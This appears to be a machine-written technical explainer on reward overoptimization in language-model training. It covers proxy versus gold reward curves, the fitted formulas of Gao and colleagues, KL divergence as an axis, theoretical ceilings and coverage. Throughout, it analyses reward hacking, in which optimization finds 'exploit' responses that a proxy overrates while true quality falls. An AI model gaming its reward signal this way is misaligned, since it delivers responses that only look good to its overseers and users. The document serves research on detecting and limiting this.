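# How the starting policy and sampling settings shape reward overoptimization curves

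## How gold-versus-proxy curves are made and read

Human judgments of a language model's responses are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually train a second model to predict those judgments and then optimize the language model against these imperfect predictions. Researchers plot the predicted score and the actual quality of the responses against the amount of optimization. The predicted score keeps rising, while the actual quality typically rises, peaks and then falls. This failure, called reward overoptimization, is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

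### The working parts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every possible next token, and converts the logits z into probabilities. Whoever runs the model can set a *temperature* T, and the software divides the logits by T before the conversion:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two tokens have logits 2 and 0, the more likely one has probability 0.98 at temperature T = 0.5, 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. A low temperature therefore concentrates probability on the tokens that were already likely. A second setting, the *length cap*, limits how many tokens a response may have.

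In reinforcement learning, the language model is a *policy*, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. Changing the sampling temperature changes the policy even when the weights stay the same, which is easy to forget when a paper names only the model. The *starting policy* π₀ is the policy before optimization. It is rarely a raw pretrained model, because pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about the US president in 2006 with a jumble of dates, bills and calendar facts. Developers therefore begin with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model on example responses until it has the format and manner of an assistant.

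A *reward model* is usually a language model with an extra output that returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. It learns from pairs of responses in which a judge has marked the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that y beats y′ as 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))). The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, and a reward of zero has no special meaning.

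Studies of reward overoptimization commonly use two methods to optimize a policy against a reward model. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the policy produces responses, called *rollouts*, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, and the updated policy produces the next rollouts.

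To say how far optimization has gone, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized policy from the starting policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_{y∼π} [ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

In words: draw responses from the optimized policy, take the log of how much more probable each has become, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the starting policy gives some answer with probability 1% and the optimized policy always gives that answer, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. The cost of reaching a response thus depends on the starting policy's *coverage*, the probability it already gives to the responses one wants to reach. Many papers speak of "KL distance", which Lambert calls a colloquial term, since the quantity lacks the formal properties of a distance. (Swapping the two policies changes the number, for one thing.)

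For best-of-n, a formula gives the divergence, so there is no need to estimate it from samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that restricting a policy to a subset of its responses gives a divergence of minus the log of that subset's probability, and that best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution, so its divergence should be near log n. If no two responses tie, the exact value is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

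### A simulated truth

Actual quality is hard to plot because estimating it at dozens of points along a curve, with small differences between neighbouring points, would take an enormous number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids this by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. Within the experiment, this *gold* model's score defines quality.

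The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 series models for two epochs on the human demonstrations written for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. These models were the starting policies, and most experiments used one with 1.2 billion parameters. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same instruction. The gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 such pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. (The researchers also tried drawing the labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, but this gave noisier results.) They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained *proxy* reward models on the rest, at sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They dropped two even smaller proxies that barely beat chance.

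Next they optimized a policy against a proxy, either by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the responses with both reward models. The optimization used only the proxy scores. For best-of-n, they used one large pool of scored responses for every n instead of drawing new samples each time. They computed how often each response would have the highest proxy score in a random subset of size n, which gives low-noise values for every n up to the size of the pool.

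The curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers from the 1.2B policy, the one a 12M proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than that of "A sponge".

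Using a gold model as the simulated truth can hide some overoptimization, because gold and proxy models resemble each other more than either resembles a person. They are therefore likely to share errors, and a shared error doesn't appear as a gap between their scores. The conference version of the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), adds that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

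Recent experiments keep the design but make the gold and proxy models less alike. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70B gold model built on Llama and proxies of 0.6B to 4B built on Qwen3, with up to 300,000 comparisons. The compared responses all came from a single policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, sampled at temperature 1. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averages two gold models from different families and checks them against judge models from a third, which matched the gold verdict on about 85% of 444 test pairs. That is decent agreement, but for about one pair in seven the preferred response depends on which models do the judging.

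### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit their gold curves. They write d for the square root of the KL distance, because KL behaves like a squared distance, and R(d) for the gold reward gained since the start. For best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of gain per unit of d, and β determines how quickly the gain erodes. Both formulas use the same Greek letters, but their coefficients are not comparable because β multiplies d in one and log d in the other.

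Neither formula follows from a theory; the team found both by trial and error. The best-of-n form has stronger evidence behind it. The team proposed it after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results of an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) well. The RL form cannot be right close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the altered formula extrapolated substantially worse. Others have still found the RL form useful well outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, and reports half the fitting error of a quadratic in KL.

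Both curves have a single maximum, where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which vanishes at

d* = α / 2β, with height R(d*) = α² / 4β.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It vanishes at

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height R(d*) = βd*.

One plot in the paper shows the maximum best-of-n gold score that the formula predicts for each proxy. Its caption gives this maximum as α/2β, but that is the value of d at which the peak occurs. The peak's height is α²/4β. The units confirm that α/2β is a distance, since α is reward per unit of d and β is reward per unit of d squared. The 2023 conference version repeats the caption unchanged.

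Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose a best-of-n experiment yields α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, with gold reward in standard deviations. The peak lies at d* = 0.8/0.4 = 2, which is a KL distance of 4 nats, and its height is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. Reading the caption literally would give a maximum of 2 standard deviations, two and a half times too much. Along the curve:

| n | KL distance (nats) | d | gold reward gained |
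|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Between n = 16 and n = 1,000, a sixtyfold range, the gold reward stays within 0.09 of its maximum. With any measurement noise, an experimenter would get the peak's height about right but could easily misjudge the n at which it occurs by a factor of several. The gold reward also falls slowly after the peak. By the formula, it returns to its starting level at d = α/β = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so a best-of-n experiment will rarely show the whole fall.

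Now suppose an RL run against the same proxy yields α = 0.6 and β = 0.3. Then d* = exp(2 − 1) = 2.72, a KL distance of 7.4 nats, and the height is 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82. Because of the exponential, the peak's location is sensitive to small changes in β. If the true β were 0.33, a tenth higher, the peak would move from 7.4 nats to 5.1, a shift of 30%, while its height would drop by only 8%, to 0.75. Two papers may therefore report different RL peak locations even when their fitted coefficients and peak heights are close.

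### Four horizontal axes

Each point on a gold curve has a KL distance, a mean proxy reward, and either a value of n or a number of training steps. Researchers have used all four as the horizontal axis. As long as each quantity increases along the curve, the choice of axis changes the peak's horizontal position but not its height.

For best-of-n, KL distance is calculated from n alone, so two curves that peak at the same n also peak at the same calculated KL, whatever the model or proxy. No fixed formula converts training steps to KL. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty (a deduction from the reward for moving away from the starting policy), KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This makes d roughly proportional to steps, but the constant of proportionality varies between runs. Their 1.2B and 6B policies reached their gold peaks at almost the same KL distance,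 but the 6B policy had a smaller KL distance at any given step. The two peaks therefore nearly line up on a plot against KL but not on a plot against steps.

Comparisons between methods also depend on the axis. RL takes much more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold reward and then to lower it. In the invented example, the two peaks are nearly equal in height, but RL reaches its peak at 7.4 nats and best-of-n at 4. Most of this difference disappears when the curves are plotted against proxy reward, although in Gao and colleagues' data RL starts with a larger *proxy-gold gap* (the difference between the two rewards at the same amount of optimization) and reaches a higher gold peak. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports a similar result with human labelers, who judged best-of-n and PPO policies with equal average reward to be similar in quality, even though the PPO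 policy was further from the supervised baseline in KL.

KL counts every change in the policy, including changes that don't affect any reward model's score. A policy that switched from British to American spelling in all its responses would increase its KL distance but might gain no reward. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a good deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL gives clean trends within one method of optimization but should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods. The same caution should apply to any comparison where the starting policy or the sampling settings change, since these can also alter how much KL accompanies a given gain in reward.

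Newer papers show how the choice of axis affects whether results can be compared across setups. Wang and colleagues report their RL results by training step. In one run the gold reward peaks at step 370 of 600 and then stays flat, with no significant decline, which they attribute to their KL penalty. Step counts are hard to compare between runs with different learning rates or batch sizes. Their capture index, 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain), is easier to compare because it relates the two rewards directly and needs no other axis. In that run it rises from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, so by the end 39% of the proxy's gain had no counterpart in gold reward. For best-of-n they go up to n = 256, at most about 4.5 nats, which would be barely past the peak in the invented example. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) excludes its KL curves from its quantitative evidence because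 the preprocessing behind the KL coordinates can no longer be fully reconstructed, and fits the height of the gold peak instead.

### Where the curve starts

Both formulas start at zero on the vertical axis (R(0) = 0), so Gao and colleagues shift each reward model's scores to make the starting policy average zero. The 2023 version justifies the shift on the grounds that rewards are translation invariant, meaning that adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores does not change any comparison.

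That argument justifies one constant per reward model. If an experimenter sets the average of each starting policy to zero, each policy gets its own constant, and their reward levels can no longer be compared. Suppose policy A starts at a gold reward of 0 and peaks at 0.8, while policy B, after better fine-tuning, starts at 0.5 and peaks at 0.9. After recentering, A peaks at 0.8 and B at 0.4. B now looks like the policy that responds poorly to optimization, although its responses are better than A's at both the start and the peak. Even where B's recentered curve has dropped back to zero, its responses are half a standard deviation better than A's were at the start. For their RL comparison of two policy sizes, Gao and colleagues show the plot both ways, with the original starting heights and with all runs starting at zero. Readers of other papers often have to work out which kind of plot they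 are looking at.

Recentering can also hide a disagreement between proxy and gold that was there from the start. Wang and colleagues avoid this by normalizing every reward model once, on the pooled responses of all three of their fine-tuned starting policies. On that common scale, proxies overrated responses from policies of their own model family, relative to gold, by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations before any selection. This excess hardly changed as n grew to 256, so optimization had not produced it. If they had set each policy's average to zero under each reward model, the plot would have shown only that the slopes were alike.

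The unit of reward can also mislead. Multiplying all gold rewards by a constant multiplies α and β by the same constant, which changes the height of the peak but not its location. So if an experimenter divides gold rewards by the standard deviation of each starting policy's own scores, a policy whose responses vary little, such as one sampled at low temperature, will seem to gain more than it does.

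### What the coefficients leave open

Gao and colleagues write that α and β may depend on the size of the proxy, the size of its training set, "and so on". That last phrase would cover fine-tuning, temperature and the length cap, which they don't name. They measured the effect of proxy size in detail, with the policy held at 1.2B parameters, and found that α and β changed smoothly. The paper's table of eight hyperparameters includes 256 timesteps per rollout but no sampling temperature.

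The curve's shape may depend on the starting policy and sampling settings as well as on the reward model. A different starting policy could raise or lower the point where the curve begins. It could change α, if good responses are easier or harder to find among its samples, or β, if its samples lead sooner to responses that the proxy misjudges. It could also change only the number of training steps per nat of KL divergence, which would move the peak on a plot against training steps but not on a plot against KL divergence.

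The starting policy can also affect the curve through the proxy. In the original design, the proxy trains on pairs of the policy's own responses, so changing the policy and repeating the whole procedure also produces a different reward model. Keeping the old proxy avoids this, but it must then score responses from a policy that did not supply its training data. Wang and colleagues compromise by training every proxy on one pool of data, to which all three of their starting policies contribute equally.

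## What theory says about the starting policy

The α and β in the two formulas are fitted to data, so they cannot predict the curve for a starting policy that nobody has yet optimized. Several mathematical results partly solve this problem. They relate the largest possible gain, and sometimes the peak's location, to how much the starting policy's responses vary in quality and how often it produces good or badly overrated ones. All of these results rest on assumptions that real language models only partly meet.

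### A ceiling on the gold gain

Aouad and colleagues prove that if the gold rewards of the starting policy's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then a policy at a KL distance of K from the starting policy has a mean gold reward of at most μ + σ√(2K).

Take any function f of the response and define a reweighted policy q(y) = π₀(y) e^f(y) / E_π₀[e^f]. A KL divergence is never negative, so KL(π ‖ q) ≥ 0 for every policy π. Writing this out and rearranging gives

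E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[e^f]

Now choose f = t(R − μ) for some t > 0. For a Gaussian, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gold gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

This argument doesn't involve the proxy, so the ceiling applies even to an experimenter who optimizes the gold reward directly. Such an experimenter can get close to the ceiling. For example, the best of 1,000 Gaussian draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the ceiling at the corresponding KL of 5.9 nats is 3.44. The ceiling is a straight line with slope 1.41σ when plotted against d, the square root of KL, so the α of a best-of-n fit cannot exceed 1.41σ if the formula holds all the way down to d = 0.

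A starting policy whose responses vary less in quality can therefore improve less. Halving σ halves the ceiling on the gain at every KL distance, and reaching the original ceiling then takes four times the KL. For best-of-n, that means going from n = 10 to about n = 740. Fine-tuning that makes every response about equally good could lower σ, and so could a low sampling temperature. Because the gain is measured from each policy's own starting quality, a policy with a lower ceiling may still end up with better responses.

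Here σ is the standard deviation of gold scores among responses to the same prompt. Gold scores also vary between prompts, because some prompts are harder, but best-of-n only chooses among responses to one prompt, so it can't exploit that variation. A standard deviation pooled over all prompts will therefore overstate the possible gain.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the same ceiling also holds for any reward with sub-Gaussian tails, not just Gaussian ones. Sub-Gaussian here means that extreme values are no more common than under a Gaussian of spread σ. For the heavier "sub-gamma" tails, the ceiling becomes σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures how heavy the tail is. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the ceiling at 8 nats rises from 4 to 8. Mroueh concludes that no better algorithm can exceed the square-root ceiling, but that a starting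 policy with a heavier upper tail of rewards can raise it. Two starting policies with the same mean and spread may therefore differ in how much reward optimization can gain, if one of them occasionally produces an output with very high reward.

When the gold reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ceiling is nearly useless. Such a reward is sub-Gaussian with σ of at most 0.5. A starting policy that is right 70% of the time can gain at most 0.3, and the ceiling is already higher than that at n = 2.

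### A second ceiling from the number of comparisons

The proxy has learned from a limited number of comparisons, M, and Aouad and colleagues derive a second ceiling from this. In their model there is a large universe of possible responses, each with an independent Gaussian gold reward, and a fraction p of them are admissible answers to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. About everything else the data are silent, so any other response has an expected gold reward of μ. For a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared responses are admissible, and the most anyone can do is pick the best of those. The gold gain is therefore at most

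σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The smaller of the two ceilings applies. With M = 300,000, they meet at 13.3 nats (5.2σ) when p = 1 and at 6.4 nats (3.6σ) when p = 0.001. Doubling the data adds at most 0.69 nats to the useful KL distance. Both ceilings depend on the starting policy through σ, so more comparisons make up for a lack of variety in its responses only very slowly.

Two assumptions behind the second ceiling are doubtful. The first is that rewards are independent, so a comparison between two responses carries no information about a third. A real reward model generalizes from one response to similar ones, and the paper represents this only through a single number, p, which nobody can measure directly. The second is that the starting policy is "reward-blind", meaning that its choice among admissible responses does not depend on their quality. Supervised fine-tuning is meant to give better responses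 more probability, so a fine-tuned policy's own probabilities carry information about quality that no comparison supplied. The first ceiling does not need this second assumption. The predicted growth with √(log M) nevertheless fits the team's experiments well.

The gold reward curve in this model also has no peak. The proof that the ceilings can nearly be reached uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected gold reward given the data. For a policy that chooses based on those data, the expected proxy and gold rewards are then equal, so raising one raises the other. The gold curve flattens once the policy has used all the information in the data, and it falls only if the proxy is wrong in a particular way.

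### Noise that lowers the slope but makes no peak

An obvious candidate is random error. Suppose that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, and measure both rewards from their starting averages. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score c is then

c · σ² / (σ² + τ²)

This is a straight line through the origin with a positive slope. Selecting for a higher proxy score always selects for a higher gold reward too, but less strongly.

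In best-of-n, the winner's proxy score averages √(σ² + τ²) · M_n and its gold reward averages σ² / √(σ² + τ²) · M_n, where M_n is the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws. If noise and quality vary equally (τ = σ), the best of 1,000 averages a proxy score of 4.6σ and a gold reward of 2.3σ. With a perfect proxy, the gold reward would average 3.2σ. The gap between proxy score and gold reward grows with n even though the gold reward never falls, so a widening gap alone doesn't show that a policy has passed its peak.

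With noise, a narrow starting policy also gains less than the ceiling suggests. If τ stays at 1 and σ is halved from 1 to 0.5, the factor σ² / √(σ² + τ²) drops from 0.71 to 0.22, so the gain shrinks by more than two thirds rather than by half. This is because selection depends more on noise when there is less real variation among the samples.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, work out a version in which the error is systematic. They represent each response as a vector of features, drawn from a Gaussian whose covariance Σ belongs to the starting policy. Gold and proxy rewards are both weighted sums of the features, but the proxy also gives weight to some features that have no bearing on quality. Best-of-n then achieves the ideal gain multiplied by

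1 / √(1 + v/w)

where w is the variance of the gold reward under the starting policy, and v is the variance of the part of the proxy that comes from irrelevant features. Suppose the proxy likes bulleted lists. If one starting policy uses them in half of its responses and another never does, the same reward model will waste selection on the first and not on the second. So the slope of a gold curve belongs to the policy and the proxy jointly.

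But the factor is the same for every n, so this model has no peak either. The paper presents the model as a simplified account of reward hacking, but it doesn't reproduce the paper's own experiments with grade-school mathematics, in which accuracy rises and then falls.

If the proxy's errors are bounded, the fall in gold reward is too. Suppose the proxy never differs from gold by more than e. Then the response with the highest proxy score has a gold reward within 2e of the best response in the sample. The best response in a larger sample is at least as good on average, so the curve can never fall more than 2e below its peak. A deep fall therefore requires large errors somewhere among the responses that selection reaches. Gao and colleagues expect most of the fall in their data to come from extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the responses away from the proxy's training data, to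 where the proxy no longer tracks quality. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They attribute the β term mostly to this effect and part of the loss in α to noise, though they did not test the attribution separately.

Mroueh's account of the fall in gold reward assumes what needs explaining, that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to KL, with some constant δ. This assumption adds a negative term, −δ · KL, to the upper bound on gold reward. The bound resembles Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with β in the role of δ, but the KL in its negative term belongs to a different policy, one optimized for the gold reward.

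A policy can exploit very large errors in the proxy reward while staying close to the starting policy in KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the proxy's error has a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more real utility than the base model. Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², so that one response in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy could behave like the starting policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise pick one of these responses. Its KL distance would be only 0.02 nats, but its average proxy reward would rise by at least 1,000. If the error were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the same 0.02 nats could add at most 0.2. A KL penalty therefore doesn't protect against heavy-tailed error, because the penalty on such a policy is tiny compared with the proxy reward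 it gains.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They prove that when error is light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high utility. This is possible only if utility has no upper limit. If utility has a maximum, even bounded errors, which have the lightest tails of all, can make it peak and then collapse completely.

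### A small example with a peak

Suppose the starting policy produces only three kinds of response to a prompt. With probability ε it produces an *exploit*, which gets the highest proxy score but a gold reward of −1. With probability g it produces a *good* response, which gets a middling proxy score and a gold reward of 1. Otherwise it produces an *ordinary* response, which gets the lowest proxy score and a gold reward of 0.

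Best-of-n returns an exploit if there is at least one in the sample, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. It returns a good response if the sample contains a good response and no exploit, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ − (1 − ε − g)ⁿ. The expected gold reward is therefore

−1 + 2(1 − ε)ⁿ − (1 − ε − g)ⁿ

As n grows, the last term vanishes quickly because good responses occur early. The middle term shrinks more slowly as exploits begin to appear, so there is a peak in between.

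| g | ε | gold at n = 1 | n at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | gold at the peak | gold at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 38 | 2.7 | 0.91 | −0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 17 | 1.9 | 0.55 | −1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 117 | 3.8 | 0.70 | −0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 170 | 4.1 | 0.53 | −0.26 |

The KL column assumes that responses within each kind also differ slightly in proxy score, so that no two tie.

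Exploits are ten times as common in the second row as in the first, and the peak comes earlier and is much lower. A change in the starting policy could cause this, for instance if fine-tuning data or a sampling setting led to more of the odd responses that the proxy scores too highly. A worse proxy could also cause it with the policy unchanged, since a response is an exploit only relative to a particular proxy that overrates it. A gold curve alone doesn't show which of the two changed.

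Good responses are five times rarer in the third row than in the first, as they might be with a weaker starting policy. The peak is again lower, but it comes later because finding a good response takes more samples. A lower peak may therefore come earlier or later than the original, and its position is some evidence of which kind of response has changed in frequency.

The second and fourth rows have the same ratio of good responses to exploits, ten to one, and nearly the same peak height. But the fourth policy produces ordinary responses 98.9% of the time, and its peak lies at ten times the n. For small g and ε the peak is close to

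n* ≈ (1/g) · log((g + ε) / 2ε)

so the ratio g/ε determines the height almost alone, while the location depends on how rare both kinds are. Recentering would reverse the order of these two rows: the second policy has the higher peak (0.55 against 0.53) but the smaller gain (0.46 against 0.53).

Increasing a policy's rate of good responses, g, raises its peak gold reward but does not make it safer under heavy optimization. At n = 1,000, far beyond the peak, the gold reward is −0.26 in all three rows with ε = 0.001, whatever the value of g.

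Reinforcement learning behaves somewhat differently on the same three kinds of response. If training with a KL penalty of strength b reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probability of each response by exp(proxy reward / b) and renormalizes. The ratio of exploits to good responses then becomes

(ε/g) · exp(m/b)

where m is the margin by which the proxy prefers exploits. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so the size of the margin makes no difference to it. Here a small margin lets training go a long way before exploits take over, and the starting policy's ratio ε/g sets how far. With good responses a hundred times as common as exploits, the two become equally common when m/b reaches 4.6. With a ratio of ten to one, this happens at 2.3.

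The example simplifies by sorting responses into three kinds, while real quality varies continuously and exploits come in many degrees. Also, no one would know ε in advance, because finding even one response with a probability of 0.001 takes about a thousand samples, each of which needs a gold score.

### Coverage and the best choice of n

In the example, 1/g is the average number of samples needed to find a good response. Coverage theory generalizes this quantity to arbitrary responses and rewards. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-n with some better policy π*, for example one that always gives a good answer. Their coverage coefficient is

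C = E_{y∼π*} [ π*(y) / π₀(y) ]

A low C means good coverage. If π* simply restricts the starting policy to its good responses, then C = 1/g, which is 10 in the first row of the table and 50 in the third. The second ingredient is the proxy's mean squared error, e², averaged over responses from the starting policy. With gold and proxy rewards between 0 and R_max, and n large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most a constant times

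R_max · C · log(R_max/e) / n + √(n · e²)

The first term is the risk of not having sampled anything good. It shrinks as n grows, but more slowly when coverage is poor. The second term is the loss from the proxy's errors. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as probable as it was under the starting policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error among selected responses is at most √n times the root-mean-square error e among the starting policy's responses. Because the first term falls with n while the second rises, the guarantee is best at an intermediate n. Poor coverage raises that n and weakens the best guarantee.

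A stricter measure of coverage, C∞, takes the largest value of the ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) instead of the average. If C∞ is finite, the best n is of the order of C∞ · log(R_max/e), and the guarantee at that n is tighter. With the unspecified constant set to one, this rule gives n of about 35, 23 and 173 for the first three rows of the table, where the true peaks are at 38, 17 and 117. These estimates are reasonably close for a rule that uses only the coverage and the average error, partly because C∞ equals C in the example. In general, C∞ can be exponentially larger than C, for instance when π* is a much more sharply peaked version of the starting policy.

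These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual curve may lie far above them. In the first row, the proxy's error lowers gold reward by 0.07 at n = 38, while the second term allows for a drop of 0.39. Since the shortfall can't exceed R_max, the guarantee also becomes trivially true once n reaches R_max²/e². With an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, that happens at n = 100.

For any given n, Huang and colleagues also construct a policy, a proxy and a gold reward that provably produce a shortfall of about √(n · e²). The construction may differ from one n to the next, so this does not show that any single curve must keep falling. They also prove that every method that works by sampling and scoring falls short by at least a quarter of √(C · e²) on some problems. Their own algorithm matches this limit up to a constant, which best-of-n does not always do even with the ideal n. The algorithm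 limits how much it raises the probability of any response, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. A falling curve therefore reflects the selection rule as well as the starting policy and the proxy.

The weakest point in applying this theory to a change of starting policy is e, because it measures the proxy's error on the starting policy's own responses. A new policy therefore has a new e, even if the reward model stays the same. If e were unchanged, better coverage would improve the guarantee and lower its best n, but the new policy may write in a style that was absent from the proxy's training data, which could raise e. Because e is an average, it can also be small when the proxy is badly wrong on rare responses. In the first row, the proxy is off by 2 points on exploits, the entire range of the gold reward, yet e is only 0.06.

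### Four possible shapes

The curves described so far rise and then fall, but other shapes are possible. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four: the gold reward improves throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises (which they call "reward grokking"), or declines from the start. Their main theorem states that these are the only possible shapes for best-of-n and some related methods, for any gold reward with finite limits.

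The derivation replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the starting policy's responses. The percentile of the best of n responses then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates nearer 1 as n grows. The curve therefore depends on the policy, the proxy and the gold reward only through one function, the average gold reward at each proxy percentile. In the three-kind example, this function is 0 over most of the range, then 1, then −1 at the highest percentiles. If exploits are more common than good responses, the curve declines from the start. If the highest-scoring responses are good and those just below them are bad, the curve falls and then rises. Changing the starting policy changes the percentiles, so the same pair of reward models can produce a curve with a different shape.

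The theorem as stated is too strong. Suppose that the top one-millionth of responses by proxy score has a gold reward of 1, the next ten-thousandth has 0, the next hundredth has 1, and the rest have 0. The best-of-n curve then has two turning points: it climbs to 0.95 near n = 460, drops to about 0.05 near n = 46,000, and climbs again towards 1 when n is in the millions. The proof applies a classical result about sign changes to a function that changes with n, a case the result doesn't cover. The conclusion still holds when the gold reward, plotted against proxy percentile, has at most one turning point.

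The paper's rule for telling the shapes apart, which uses the slope of the gold reward at the lowest and highest percentiles, also needs care. In the three-kind example both slopes are zero, so the rule predicts no peak even though there is one. The density gives a more reliable test for the start of the curve. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 changes the gold reward by exactly twice the covariance between gold reward and proxy percentile, so the curve rises at first if that covariance is positive across the starting policy's ordinary output. A positive covariance is no evidence of how the curve behaves at large n, because the gold reward then depends only on the top percentiles.

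Whether a curve has one peak matters in practice because Khalaf and colleagues also find the best n from a set of gold-scored samples by solving for the point where the slope is zero. If the curve has two turning points, this procedure could return the wrong one. Experimenters can check beforehand, in one pass through the samples, by plotting the gold reward averaged over prompts at each percentile and seeing whether it has a single hump. This average is enough because best-of-n ranks responses within each prompt, so the average curve over many prompts depends only on the average gold reward at each percentile of that ranking.

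### Coverage that changes during training

Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, so its coverage stays fixed. Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, so good coverage at the start may not last. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* using a simpler coefficient, the average number of samples a policy needs to produce an optimal response. They prove that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO descends, can make this number exponentially large even while the expected reward keeps rising, which they call *coverage collapse*.

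This happens because the algorithm changes each response's logit in proportion to the response's current probability. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6, a decent one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1/2, and the remaining probability is spread over many responses with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.62. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 1/6 × (1 − 0.62) = 0.06, and the decent one's at 1/2 × (0.9 − 0.62) = 0.14. The decent response gains probability so quickly that the best one becomes less likely, even though it has the highest reward. In the problem constructed for the theorem, finding the optimum takes at most six samples on average from the starting policy, yet training stalls on a long plateau before it recovers. A KL penalty towards the starting policy does not prevent this. The penalty must be weak to allow a near-optimal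 policy, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back noticeably only after coverage has collapsed.

The theorem concerns one constructed problem with a single prompt, a separate parameter for every response, exact gradients and a fixed learning rate. The researchers expect the collapse to persist in real training, but the theorem doesn't establish how often it happens there. The algorithm also optimizes the true reward throughout, with no proxy. Coverage collapse can therefore explain why a gold curve levels off below the height that best-of-n reaches from the same starting policy, but not why gold reward falls while the proxy rises. Plotting both rewards helps distinguish these cases, since in a pure coverage collapse they would level off together.

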